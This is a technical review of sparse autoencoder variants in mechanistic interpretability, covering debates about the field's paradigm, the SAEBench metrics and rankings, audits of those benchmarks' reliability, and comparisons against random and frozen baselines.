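Daniel Tan (2024) argued in *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms* that the problem remained. He gives the example of a quantity that rises both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. Someone without the concept of entropy might conclude that it "must be polysemantic". He also describes a thought experiment in which standard interpretability techniques fail to reveal how a microprocessor works, even though engineers understand microprocessors completely. In both cases, the investigator lacks concepts that more experiments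 of the same kind wouldn't supply.

Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, rejected the label "pre-paradigmatic" but was no happier with the state of the field. He argued that mechanistic interpretability had inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience, including the idea that representations are spread over many neurons and the use of sparse coding to separate them. He saw two "waves" within this paradigm. In the first, researchers studied neurons, and polysemanticity became a problem. In the second, which began with *Toy Models of Superposition*, they adopted SAEs as the solution. Shrinkage then appeared as an anomaly, and Sharkey named the Gated, TopK, ProLU and JumpReLU papers among the "flurry of work" that followed.

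By June 2025, Sharkey thought the second wave was in crisis. His list of unsolved anomalies includes the lack of a good definition of a feature, features that need several dimensions, feature splitting and absorption, and mixed results on practical tasks. He suggested parameter decomposition as a possible replacement, which breaks down a network's weights rather than its activations. He and his team work on this method, and he acknowledged that it wasn't yet robust or scalable enough to show that it resolves the anomalies in practice.

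Sharkey described his argument as vague and partly subjective, and he conceded that the field could reasonably be called pre-paradigmatic if one sees it as a branch of machine learning. Some of the dispute is about the word "pre-paradigmatic", which people may only use to mean that a field has no good paradigm yet. Sharkey is persuasive about where the methods came from. But an exemplar is supposed to be a solved problem, and borrowing concepts from neuroscience is different from inheriting one. Sharkey also says that computational neuroscience hasn't made a huge amount of progress.

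In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) recommends "rapid normal science on the network itself", by which he means examining neurons and their connections directly and using AI agents to test large numbers of explanations. He contrasts this with starting from a list of supposed features and designing "increasingly sophisticated reconstruction objectives" to extract them, which is a fair description of the SAE variants. He does so because he no longer believes superposition explains the classic polysemantic neurons, a claim that many in the field would dispute. In Kuhn's terms, he is asking colleagues to adopt a new paradigm and then do normal science within it.

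### Three tests of progress

We can judge each variant by asking three questions from this debate, without settling what a paradigm is.

To tell whether a fix repaired the defect it named, we have to measure the defect itself, because the overall score can improve for other reasons. Gated SAEs removed shrinkage, for example, but most of their gain in fidelity had other causes. For ProLU, the direct check is whether a latent doubles when the activation does, and a better curve on the usual plot doesn't establish that. Some designs pass automatically, so we learn little when they pass. A TopK SAE can't miss its target for L0 during training, and a turn-averaged SAE is bound to produce fewer activations to read.

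A variant's gain is more informative when it also appears on measures the variant was not designed to improve. OrtSAE penalizes similar decoder directions, so we would expect its directions to be less similar, and a gain at removing an unwanted concept would be more informative. Explained variance and the damage to the model's predictions are not independent checks, because both depend on reconstruction. The comparison also has to be fair on everything else, including L0, training data and, as the Switch SAE shows, compute and width. It should also include measures on which the variant does worse, such as the turn-averaged SAE's lower score at telling messages apart.

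A comparison between two SAEs, such as JumpReLU and Gated, can't count against the three assumptions, because whichever wins is still an SAE. Testing the assumptions requires a comparison from outside the family, such as random directions, a linear probe, the network's own neurons, or a model with some known features. Researchers also need to say beforehand what result would change their minds. Even a clear failure may not count against all three assumptions. If a trained dictionary did no better than a random one, that would count against the training method but leave open whether activations are sparse sums of feature directions.

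## What does SAEBench measure, and which variant did best?

The papers that introduced the 2024 variants are hard to compare because they used different language models, widths, amounts of training data and baselines. Nearly all of them also ranked designs by reconstruction at a fixed L0, which doesn't show whether the latents match the network's features.

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to deal with both problems. They trained seven SAE designs on the same activations and scored them on eight metrics, only one of which measures reconstruction. They released a trial version in December 2024 and the full version in March 2025. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) calls it the standard benchmark for SAEs.

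### An earlier test on board games

Several of the same researchers had already tested SAEs in a setting where they knew many of the features an SAE should find. For *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, they trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two small language models, one that plays chess and one that plays Othello. The models' only input is a list of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". But linear probes can recover the position of every piece from the models' activations, so the models evidently represent the board. The researchers could therefore look for 768 yes-or-no properties in chess, each being whether one of 12 kinds of piece is on one of 64 squares, and 128 in Othello.

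The team used two scores. For coverage, they found the latent that best detects each property and averaged the F1 scores of these latents. For board reconstruction, they used 1,000 games to find latents that are right about some property at least 95% of the time when active. They then predicted the boards in 1,000 other games from those latents together. The best results were:

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
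|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Coverage is much lower than reconstruction because a latent can be precise but narrow. Suppose a latent is active only when there is a knight on f3 and White has castled. Its precision for detecting a knight on f3 is perfect, but if it is active in only 30% of the positions with a knight there, its F1 score is 0.46. Several such latents could together detect nearly every knight on f3. The SAEs therefore captured most of the board but seldom had a single latent that reliably detected a particular piece on a particular square. Either training had not found the model's features, or the model's features are combinations of pieces that the researchers hadn't thought to list.

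The board scores also showed differences that don't appear on the usual plot of fidelity against L0. SAEs with 8,192 latents looked no better on that plot than SAEs with 4,096, but they did better on both board scores. Gated SAEs recovered more of the prediction loss than ReLU SAEs trained with p-annealing, yet the two had similar coverage. The method doesn't transfer to ordinary language models, however, because nobody has a list of the features they should contain.

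### Eight metrics

For language models, Karvonen and colleagues fell back on tests that use concepts people have already labelled, such as professions, languages and first letters. They also included two tests that need no labels.

One of the label-free tests is loss recovered, the same fidelity score as in the earlier papers. The other is automated interpretation, which uses the explain-then-predict method with GPT-4o mini. After describing a latent, GPT-4o mini gets 14 unlabelled passages, four that activate the latent and ten chosen at random, and predicts which ones activate it. The score is its accuracy over 1,000 latents, and Karvonen and colleagues treat a high score as a sign that people could understand the latents too. A judge that always answered "inactive" would still score about 71% (ten out of 14), so the useful range of scores is narrower than it looks.

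Sparse probing checks whether a labelled concept has its own latent. It uses 35 tasks from five datasets, such as recognizing a profession from a biography or a programming language from a piece of code. (SAEBench later added a version with 113 datasets.) For each task, the researchers pick the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then train a simple classifier on that latent alone. High accuracy suggests that the concept is concentrated in one latent.

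The absorption score adapts the first-letter test of Chanin and colleagues to also count partial absorption, which Karvonen and colleagues often saw. If the main "starts with S" latents contribute 3 units along the probe's direction and other latents contribute 1, the absorption score for that word is 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25. SAEBench's charts show 1 minus the average score, so a high value means general latents have few gaps.

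The remaining four metrics involve changing some latents and checking what else changes. Spurious correlation removal, or SCR, starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Its training biographies include only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely partly on gender. The researchers then set to zero the latents that matter most for gender, 20 of them in the main results, and test the classifier on a balanced set of biographies:

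SCR = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 65% to 74% and an unbiased classifier reaches 95%, the score is 9/30, or 0.3. A high score is meant to show that a few latents contain most of the information about gender and little about profession.

Targeted probe perturbation, or TPP, applies the same idea to several classes at once, each with its own classifier. Suppose zeroing the latents for "dentist" lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the other classifiers' accuracy by an average of 4. The score is the difference, 0.26. A high score suggests that each class has separate latents.

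The unlearning metric tests whether an SAE can be used to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. SAEBench selects latents that are often active on biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia, and sets them to negative values whenever they activate. It tries several settings, discards any that push accuracy on unrelated subjects below 99%, and reports the one that lowers accuracy on a biology test the most. A high score means the SAE can remove the knowledge with few side effects.

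### Moving Paris to Japan

RAVEL, which Karvonen and colleagues adapted from an existing benchmark, tests whether a researcher can change one fact a language model has learned about something without changing the others. For example, the edited model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak.

The language model reads one text that mentions Paris and another that mentions Tokyo, and the SAE encodes the activation at each city's name. A trained mask, which is a list of ones and zeros, picks out the latents that matter for a city's country. Those latents get their Tokyo values, and the rest keep their Paris values. The decoder turns the edited latents back into an activation, which replaces the original one for Paris. The language model then completes two sentences, "Paris is in the country of" and "People in Paris speak the language".

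| Country given | Language given | Cause | Isolation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | French | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | Japanese | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| France | French | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The cause score is the share of edits that change the targeted fact, the isolation score is the share of other facts that survive, and the final score is the average of the two. An edit that changes nothing therefore scores about 0.5, as does one that replaces every fact about Paris with Tokyo's. The practical ceiling is below 1; a supervised method that learned both its own directions and a mask scored 0.87. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) got a final score of 0.71 for a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. Its cause score was 0.68, which implies an isolation score of about 0.74.

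The facts about cities also aren't fully independent. They include continent, country and language, so a perfect edit to the country alone would make the model say that Paris is in Japan and in Europe.

Karvonen and colleagues added SCR and TPP because RAVEL and the unlearning metric share a weakness. A large change to a few latents can alter the model's answer even if the concept is spread over many. Setting latents to zero is a stricter test because the concept disappears only if the researchers have found every latent that carries it.

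### The seven designs

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs: ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, p-anneal and a Matryoshka SAE with BatchTopK selection. They trained each design on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and target L0s of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. This produced more than 200 SAEs, all trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. Running all the metrics on one SAE takes about two hours on a consumer graphics card, plus some setup that researchers can reuse for other SAEs.

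The designs that rely on a penalty often missed their L0 targets. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, measured many of the released SAEs in order to use them as starting points for yet another variant. These are the Gemma SAEs they grouped together at an L0 of roughly 80, with the increase in prediction loss and the actual L0 in brackets:

| Width | ReLU | JumpReLU | TopK |
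|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.469 (85) | 0.188 (84) | 0.219 (80) |
| 16,384 | 0.250 (111) | 0.125 (86) | 0.125 (80) |
| 65,536 | 0.156 (127) | 0.094 (86) | 0.094 (80) |

At the largest width, the ReLU SAE increases the model's loss by about two thirds more than the JumpReLU and TopK SAEs do, while using around 50% more latents. JumpReLU and TopK show no difference from each other, though the loss is measured only in steps of about 0.016. The loss recovered is 98.4% for ReLU and 99.0% for both JumpReLU and TopK.

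### Matryoshka on five metrics out of eight

At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs scored best on loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-anneal and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most of the differences disappeared, and only p-anneal and ReLU were still clearly behind.

The ranking was very different on the other metrics. Among the widest SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, at L0s of 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sparse probing. Karvonen and colleagues report a lead of 30% to 40% on absorption and SCR. The lead on sparse probing was small, and in their online summary they describe Matryoshka as only "near best" there. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs often had no advantage.

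These results agree with those of Bussmann and colleagues, but the two papers are not independent. Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda worked on both, and Bussmann and colleagues took their baselines and tests from SAEBench.

TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and p-anneal SAEs were often hard to tell apart on anything except reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs behaved alike at low L0 in *Sparse but Wrong*, and performed about equally well on artificial activations with known features in *SynthSAEBench*.

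The original ReLU design came last on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, but it did about as well as the others on unlearning. Wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the best single-latent probing scores.

The ReLU result on absorption reversed between the two releases. In December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues reported that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more absorption than ReLU SAEs, and they presented this as a harmful side effect of pursuing better reconstruction. They then retrained the ReLU SAEs with a newer recipe from Anthropic and found that ReLU had the most absorption of any design. They think the first ReLU SAEs had low absorption because so many of their latents were dead. The newer designs' apparent disadvantage was probably an artefact of a badly trained baseline, which is a reason for caution about the other rankings as well.

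### Width, sparsity and the choice of model

Wider SAEs scored better on loss recovered and automated interpretation in every design, but most designs got worse on absorption and SCR. Matryoshka SAEs lost only a little on absorption and generally improved on SCR, so their lead was largest at 65,000 latents and small or absent in narrower SAEs. ReLU SAEs also improved on SCR between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, but from the lowest scores of any design. The Gemma Scope SAEs, which go up to 1 million latents, also did worse on absorption, SCR and TPP as they got wider.

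Scores on SCR may decline because zeroing 20 latents affects a smaller fraction of a wider dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues checked this by varying the number of latents from 5 to 500, and most designs still tended to get worse as the dictionary widened. They suspect that feature splitting and absorption are the cause, which would explain why Matryoshka SAEs are the exception.

No single L0 suited every metric:

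| Metric | Best L0 | Leading design at 65,000 latents and L0 40–200 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | High | BatchTopK up to 100, then little difference |
| Automated interpretation | Low | BatchTopK and Matryoshka about level |
| Sparse probing | Moderate for most designs | Matryoshka, narrowly |
| Absorption | High | Matryoshka |
| SCR | About 20 to 200 | Matryoshka |
| TPP | Above 400 | Matryoshka |
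| RAVEL | Above 400 | Matryoshka |
| Unlearning | Varies | No clear leader |

Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They had not expected TPP and RAVEL scores to be best at such a high L0, and they suggest that an SAE with few active latents has to pack several concepts into each one. This is consistent with *Sparse but Wrong*, which found that an SAE mixes correlated features when its L0 is too low. But SCR is built on nearly the same idea as TPP and doesn't show the same pattern, so the pattern may come partly from the metrics. Chanin later advised against using either SCR or TPP.

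Matryoshka SAEs' advantage on SCR also did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think that a model this small represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work, so they base their main conclusions on Gemma 2 2B. This is plausible, since the smaller model has learned less. Even so, Matryoshka's win on five metrics comes from one layer of one language model, at one width.

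### Checks against simpler baselines

Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights to test whether the metrics reflect what a language model has learned. The SAEs for the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR, as they should. They did only slightly better on automated interpretation, so a latent can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the model learned. On TPP, the SAEs for the random model scored higher. Karvonen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because TPP measures changes in the accuracy of classifiers that were much worse to begin with on the random model.

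SAEs also beat the obvious alternatives within a trained model. On automated interpretation, Gemma Scope latents scored well above MLP neurons, single coordinates of the residual stream and principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. A single coordinate of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream scored only 0.65 on sparse probing, and every SAE did significantly better. But these are weak baselines, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods outperform SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks.

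Many scores were close to their final values after 50 million of the 500 million training tokens. Ghosh and colleagues later found that SAEs trained on as few as 5 million tokens scored close to the fully trained versions on TPP and often did better on absorption.

### Did better reconstruction carry over?

Karvonen and colleagues concluded that gains on the usual proxy metrics do not reliably lead to better results elsewhere. They still consider a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity necessary, but not sufficient. Their main evidence is Matryoshka SAEs, which a researcher looking only at reconstruction would have rejected, even though they did best on most other tests. In a smaller example, gated SAEs recovered more of the loss than p-anneal SAEs but consistently had more absorption.

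Reconstruction has some value as a proxy, since ReLU SAEs had much worse reconstruction than the other designs and were also the worst on four of the other metrics. The small differences in reconstruction among TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs mostly did not come with differences on the other metrics, but the JumpReLU and BatchTopK papers had presented gains of about that size as their main result.

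## Can the benchmarks tell a good autoencoder from a bad one?

In May 2026 Chanin, one of the researchers who built SAEBench, published an audit of six of its tests: RAVEL, SCR, TPP, automated interpretation, and the five-dataset and 113-dataset versions of sparse probing. Chanin checked whether rerunning a test with a new random seed gives an SAE the same score, whether scores rise as an SAE trains, and whether they agree with the right answer on artificial data. SCR and TPP, which had both counted towards Matryoshka's win, did so badly that Chanin advised researchers to stop using them.

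### How big does a difference have to be?

Most of the tests are partly random, for example in which texts or latents they sample. To measure this noise, Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 65,000 latents. If the five scores have a standard deviation of s, two SAEs that are each tested once must differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. The 3.93 is √2 times 2.78, where the √2 accounts for noise in both scores and the 2.78 accounts for estimating s from only five runs.

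| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing, five datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 20 latents zeroed | 0.263 | 0.03 |
| TPP, 20 latents zeroed | 0.045 | 0.06 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. SCR is less noisy. SAEBench reported a lead of 30% to 40% for Matryoshka SAEs, which would be about 0.08 to 0.1 on the SCR scale, too large to be noise. Matryoshka's narrow lead on the five-dataset version of probing is more doubtful.

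These thresholds cover only the randomness in the tests. Training an SAE again from a different seed produces a different SAE, which adds more.

### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens each, and tested them at checkpoints. Scores on RAVEL, automated interpretation and both kinds of probing rose as training went on. TPP scores fell for all four SAEs when the test zeroed 50 or more latents. SCR scores for the BatchTopK SAEs fell no matter how many latents the test zeroed. With 20 latents zeroed, they dropped by about 0.07 per billion tokens, while one Matryoshka SAE gained 0.008.

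Chanin takes a falling score as a sign that the metric is responding to something other than quality, but an SAE can improve in general while getting worse at what the test measures. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on very little data often had less absorption than fully trained ones. If absorption grows during training, a concept such as gender will be spread over more latents, and zeroing 20 of them should remove less of it. That would explain why SCR fell for BatchTopK but not for a Matryoshka SAE. It doesn't as easily explain why TPP fell for all four SAEs.

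To see whether SAEBench can distinguish similar SAEs, Chanin also trained Matryoshka SAEs with four settings, which differed only in how many levels the loss sampled at each training step. Chanin used three training seeds for each setting, then split the variation in every score into the parts due to the setting, the seed and the checkpoint. For SCR with 20 latents, 15% of the variation came from the setting and 68% from the seed.

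The setting explained more than 20% of the variation in only seven of 34 scores, a share that pure noise would produce less than once in a thousand times. Some tests count more than once among the 34 because they were run with different numbers of latents. Four of the seven scores were basic statistics: squared error, explained variance, the similarity between an activation and its reconstruction, and the share of latents that are alive. The other three were RAVEL, probing on 113 datasets with one latent, and the same probing with five latents. On nine scores, including single-latent probing on five datasets, each seed had a different winner.

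SAEBench can probably still detect large differences between designs. The metrics gave broadly similar rankings of the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, which differ much more than the four Matryoshka settings do. The average rank correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the four settings. Those settings may barely differ in quality, in which case a good metric shouldn't separate them either. But most comparisons in this field are between similar designs, and a researcher who trains each version once may be choosing the version with the luckier seed.

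### Comparing scores with known features

A precise metric can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs, each with 4,096 latents, on the artificial activations of *SynthSAEBench*, and ranked them by how closely their decoder directions matched the true ones. A good metric should rank the SAEs similarly.

Sparse probing did reasonably well. For concepts that the SAEs had room to represent, its rank correlation with the true quality of the directions was between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the concept and the number of latents. But its scores saturated with 16 latents, where nearly every trained SAE could detect a single feature with over 99% accuracy even though the average match between true and learned directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

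With ten latents zeroed, TPP had almost no correlation with the quality of the directions (−0.03). SCR's correlation was 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to score lower with 500. The correlation was still positive at 20 latents, the number in SAEBench's main results, so SCR has some value there. But even with ten latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features, so I would not rely on it to rank designs.

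Chanin couldn't check RAVEL or automated interpretation in this way, because they need real text or a real language model.

*SynthSAEBench* also shows that SAEs fall short of the ideal even when activations are constructed as sparse sums of feature directions, as SAEs assume. The best SAEs reached an F1 score of only about 0.88 at detecting the known features, compared with 0.974 for linear probes trained with labels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a wrong assumption about activations therefore can't be the only cause of SAEs' failures. Part of the shortfall comes from having four times as many features as latents, which encourages hedging. They kept this mismatch on purpose because they think SAEs for real language models face it too.

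Matching Pursuit SAEs show particularly clearly that good reconstruction does not guarantee good latents. This design picks its active latents one at a time, choosing each to reduce the error left by the ones before. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it had the highest explained variance of the five designs but poor latents. When they packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its recovery of the features got worse. The more flexible encoder was using accidental overlaps between features to lower the error.

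### What is left of Matryoshka's lead?

With SCR and TPP excluded, Matryoshka SAEs lead on absorption, RAVEL and, narrowly, sparse probing. Their lead is largest on absorption, but the audit didn't cover that metric, and the Matryoshka loss is designed to reduce absorption. RAVEL scores are precise and improve with training, so they are the best remaining evidence from a language model that the design helps with something besides absorption.

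*SynthSAEBench* gives Matryoshka SAEs some support that doesn't depend on SCR or TPP. They had the best latents, the results varied very little over five seeds, and they kept their lead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations between features, how often features were active, or the depth of the hierarchy. But Korznikov and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained four designs on the same benchmark. At an L0 of 20, the average similarity between true and learned features was 0.31 for Matryoshka, 0.32 for BatchTopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU and 0.64 for TopK. Matryoshka was also last at an L0 of 100.

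The two teams used different training recipes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents at each Matryoshka level and adjusted the JumpReLU settings for this data, while Korznikov and colleagues carried over the settings from another experiment. The teams also measured similarity differently, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso left TopK out of their comparison. Neither team tested which of these differences matters. It seems safe to say that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but whether they learn better features overall is still an open question.

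### Random parts in place of learned ones

Chanin's audit mostly compares SAEs with each other. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues compared them with versions that could learn only some of what an SAE normally learns. If a high score shows that training found the network's features, an SAE with random parts should do much worse. They used three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder baseline, the decoder directions stay at random values throughout training, while the encoder learns as usual.
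- In the frozen encoder baseline, the encoder directions stay random. Training can change the decoder and the threshold at which each latent switches on.
- In the soft-frozen decoder baseline, each decoder direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

The headline comparison is that the baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs on automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 on single-latent probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which is the RAVEL test. These figures don't all come from the same baseline. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, are less even:

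| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 on probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 on editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline comes close to the trained SAE on every test. Korznikov and colleagues also gave the frozen decoder in this table some advantage by drawing its random directions to follow the overall spread of real activations. With directions drawn uniformly, its explained variance was 0.43.

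Changing nothing scores about 0.5 on RAVEL, so the frozen decoder's editing score of 0.55 shows barely any effect. On layer 19 of the same model, the fully trained SAE scored only 0.51, and the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Matching the trained SAE there means little, because it was hardly editing anything.

Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with baselines in 30 cases, using three seeds for each SAE. The trained SAE did significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on single-latent probing in 21, and on editing in 20. Three seeds are too few to show that the two are equal in the remaining cases, so the paper's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. But the gaps are smaller than anyone who treated these scores as proof of feature learning should have expected.

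### How much can a nearly frozen decoder learn?

The soft-frozen decoder is the most surprising baseline and also the least random. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If a latent starts in direction r, training can move it to

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r, and all three have length 1. Suppose the network has a feature along u. The latent can then reach a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. In the 2,304 dimensions of this model's activations, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with a given feature, and even the closest of the SAE's 73,728 random starting directions would usually have only about 0.09.

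Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any latent is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. This is correct, but it only rules out a latent starting within 37 degrees of the feature by chance and then aligning with it exactly. A latent could still learn a large part of the feature's direction, and their results suggest that this happened. An SAE with a frozen decoder, whose directions were also drawn uniformly at random, explained 43% of the variance. Letting the directions move by up to 37 degrees raised this to 79%, closing 84% of the gap to the fully trained SAE, which explained 85%.

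They also tried stricter limits. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, which allows about 18 degrees of rotation, explained variance was 0.69, single-latent probing 0.64 and editing 0.68. The stricter limit lowered explained variance a lot and the other two scores only a little, which supports their claim that probing and editing are insensitive to what the decoder has learned. But a latent can still reach a cosine of 0.31 with a feature under this limit, so these decoders aren't random either.

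Korznikov and colleagues reply that ordinary SAEs behave in much the same way. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its decoder directions were still close to where they began. They hypothesize that SAEs do well mainly by making small adjustments to a huge random dictionary, but their reported measurements of direction stop after 10% of training.

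### Untrained and half-trained SAEs

The frozen baselines seem to conflict with part of Chanin's audit, in which an SAE with random weights did far worse than a trained one. The difference is that Chanin's SAE had no training in either half, apart from a threshold set to give it the right L0. Chanin also tested a trained SAE after shuffling its decoder, so that every latent was active on the right tokens but contributed some other latent's direction:

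| | Trained | Decoder shuffled | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder doesn't affect probing or automated interpretation, because both tests use only the latents' activity, which the encoder determines. This explains much of what Korznikov and colleagues found. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a fully trained encoder, so there was little reason to expect it to fail these two tests. An SAE with a frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for them, and it did worse. It scored 0.64 on single-latent probing, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretation.

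The two papers report similar gaps on five-latent probing. Chanin's untrained SAE scored 0.11 below the trained one, and Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoder scored 0.12 below its trained counterpart. The datasets and SAE widths differ, so the similarity may be partly luck. But Chanin treats the gap as a clear failure by the untrained SAE, while Korznikov and colleagues call the frozen encoder's performance competitive.

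Baseline scores on these tests are high. On probing, guessing scores 0.5, and random encoder directions score about 0.74 with five latents. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will be related to any given concept by chance. On automated interpretation, the untrained SAE's 0.694 is no better than the 0.71 a judge would get by always answering "inactive". Readers who see a score of 0.79 without knowing this baseline will think the latents are easier to explain than they are.

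RAVEL and SCR do depend on the decoder, because scores on both fall sharply when it is shuffled. But an SAE can do well on RAVEL without directions that match the network's features, since the soft-frozen SAE did as well as the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of SAEs themselves, and the evidence supports that criticism.

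### A synthetic test that three designs failed

The other half of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests directly whether SAEs find known features. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding about 20 of them together. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data.

In one version, every feature was equally common, and TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In the other version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as seems likely in language. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered 7% to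 9%.

The features may not have been recoverable at all, because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions are very crowded. In *SynthSAEBench*, the average feature has a cosine of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would produce the same value in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. The same calculation gives about 0.36 for this data.

Crowding makes it hard to tell which features are present, even with a perfect dictionary. Suppose 20 features are active at strength 1, and the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each true direction. The result averages 1 for a present feature and 0 for an absent one, but interference from the 20 active features gives the absent feature's value a standard deviation of about √20/√100 = 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features will therefore score 1 or more on a typical activation. The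 same arithmetic gives practically none for *SynthSAEBench*. In the crowded benchmark, an SAE that has found the right directions will still often switch on the wrong latents, so it is rewarded less for finding them than it would be in a real network.

TopK's 99.9% nevertheless shows that the directions were recoverable in the version with equally common features. The other three designs missed them, although TopK uses the same kind of encoder. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit on each activation left it less room to find alternative solutions, but they didn't test this explanation.

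The version with unequal frequencies is harder to judge. The features' probabilities ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about a third of the features appeared less than once in 10,000 activations. The most common 8% accounted for more than half of all activity. An SAE trained to reduce average error will learn those first and may gain almost nothing from learning the rest. Some of the rarest features may have been impossible for any method to learn from the training data. TopK's 43% shows only that at least 43% of the features were learnable.

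Another problem is that these results may not carry over to language models. On Gemma 2 2B, TopK SAEs had no such advantage, and their frozen baselines were about as competitive as those of the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success was an artefact of the simplified data. If so, the failure of the other three designs could also be an artefact of that data.

The point about reconstruction does carry over. In the second version, four SAEs had the same explained variance, but one had recovered about five times as many features as the others. Nobody could have identified it from explained variance, the score that most papers on SAE variants use.

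### Autoencoders on networks that have learned nothing

Another kind of baseline randomizes the language model rather than the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each. One version was the model before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, either keeping or replacing the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that the vectors did not identify the tokens.

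In their version of automated interpretation, a language model used a latent's description to judge whether the highlighted words in a text had activated that latent. For the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while scores for the control were close to chance. Explained variance was also often similar for the trained and random versions.

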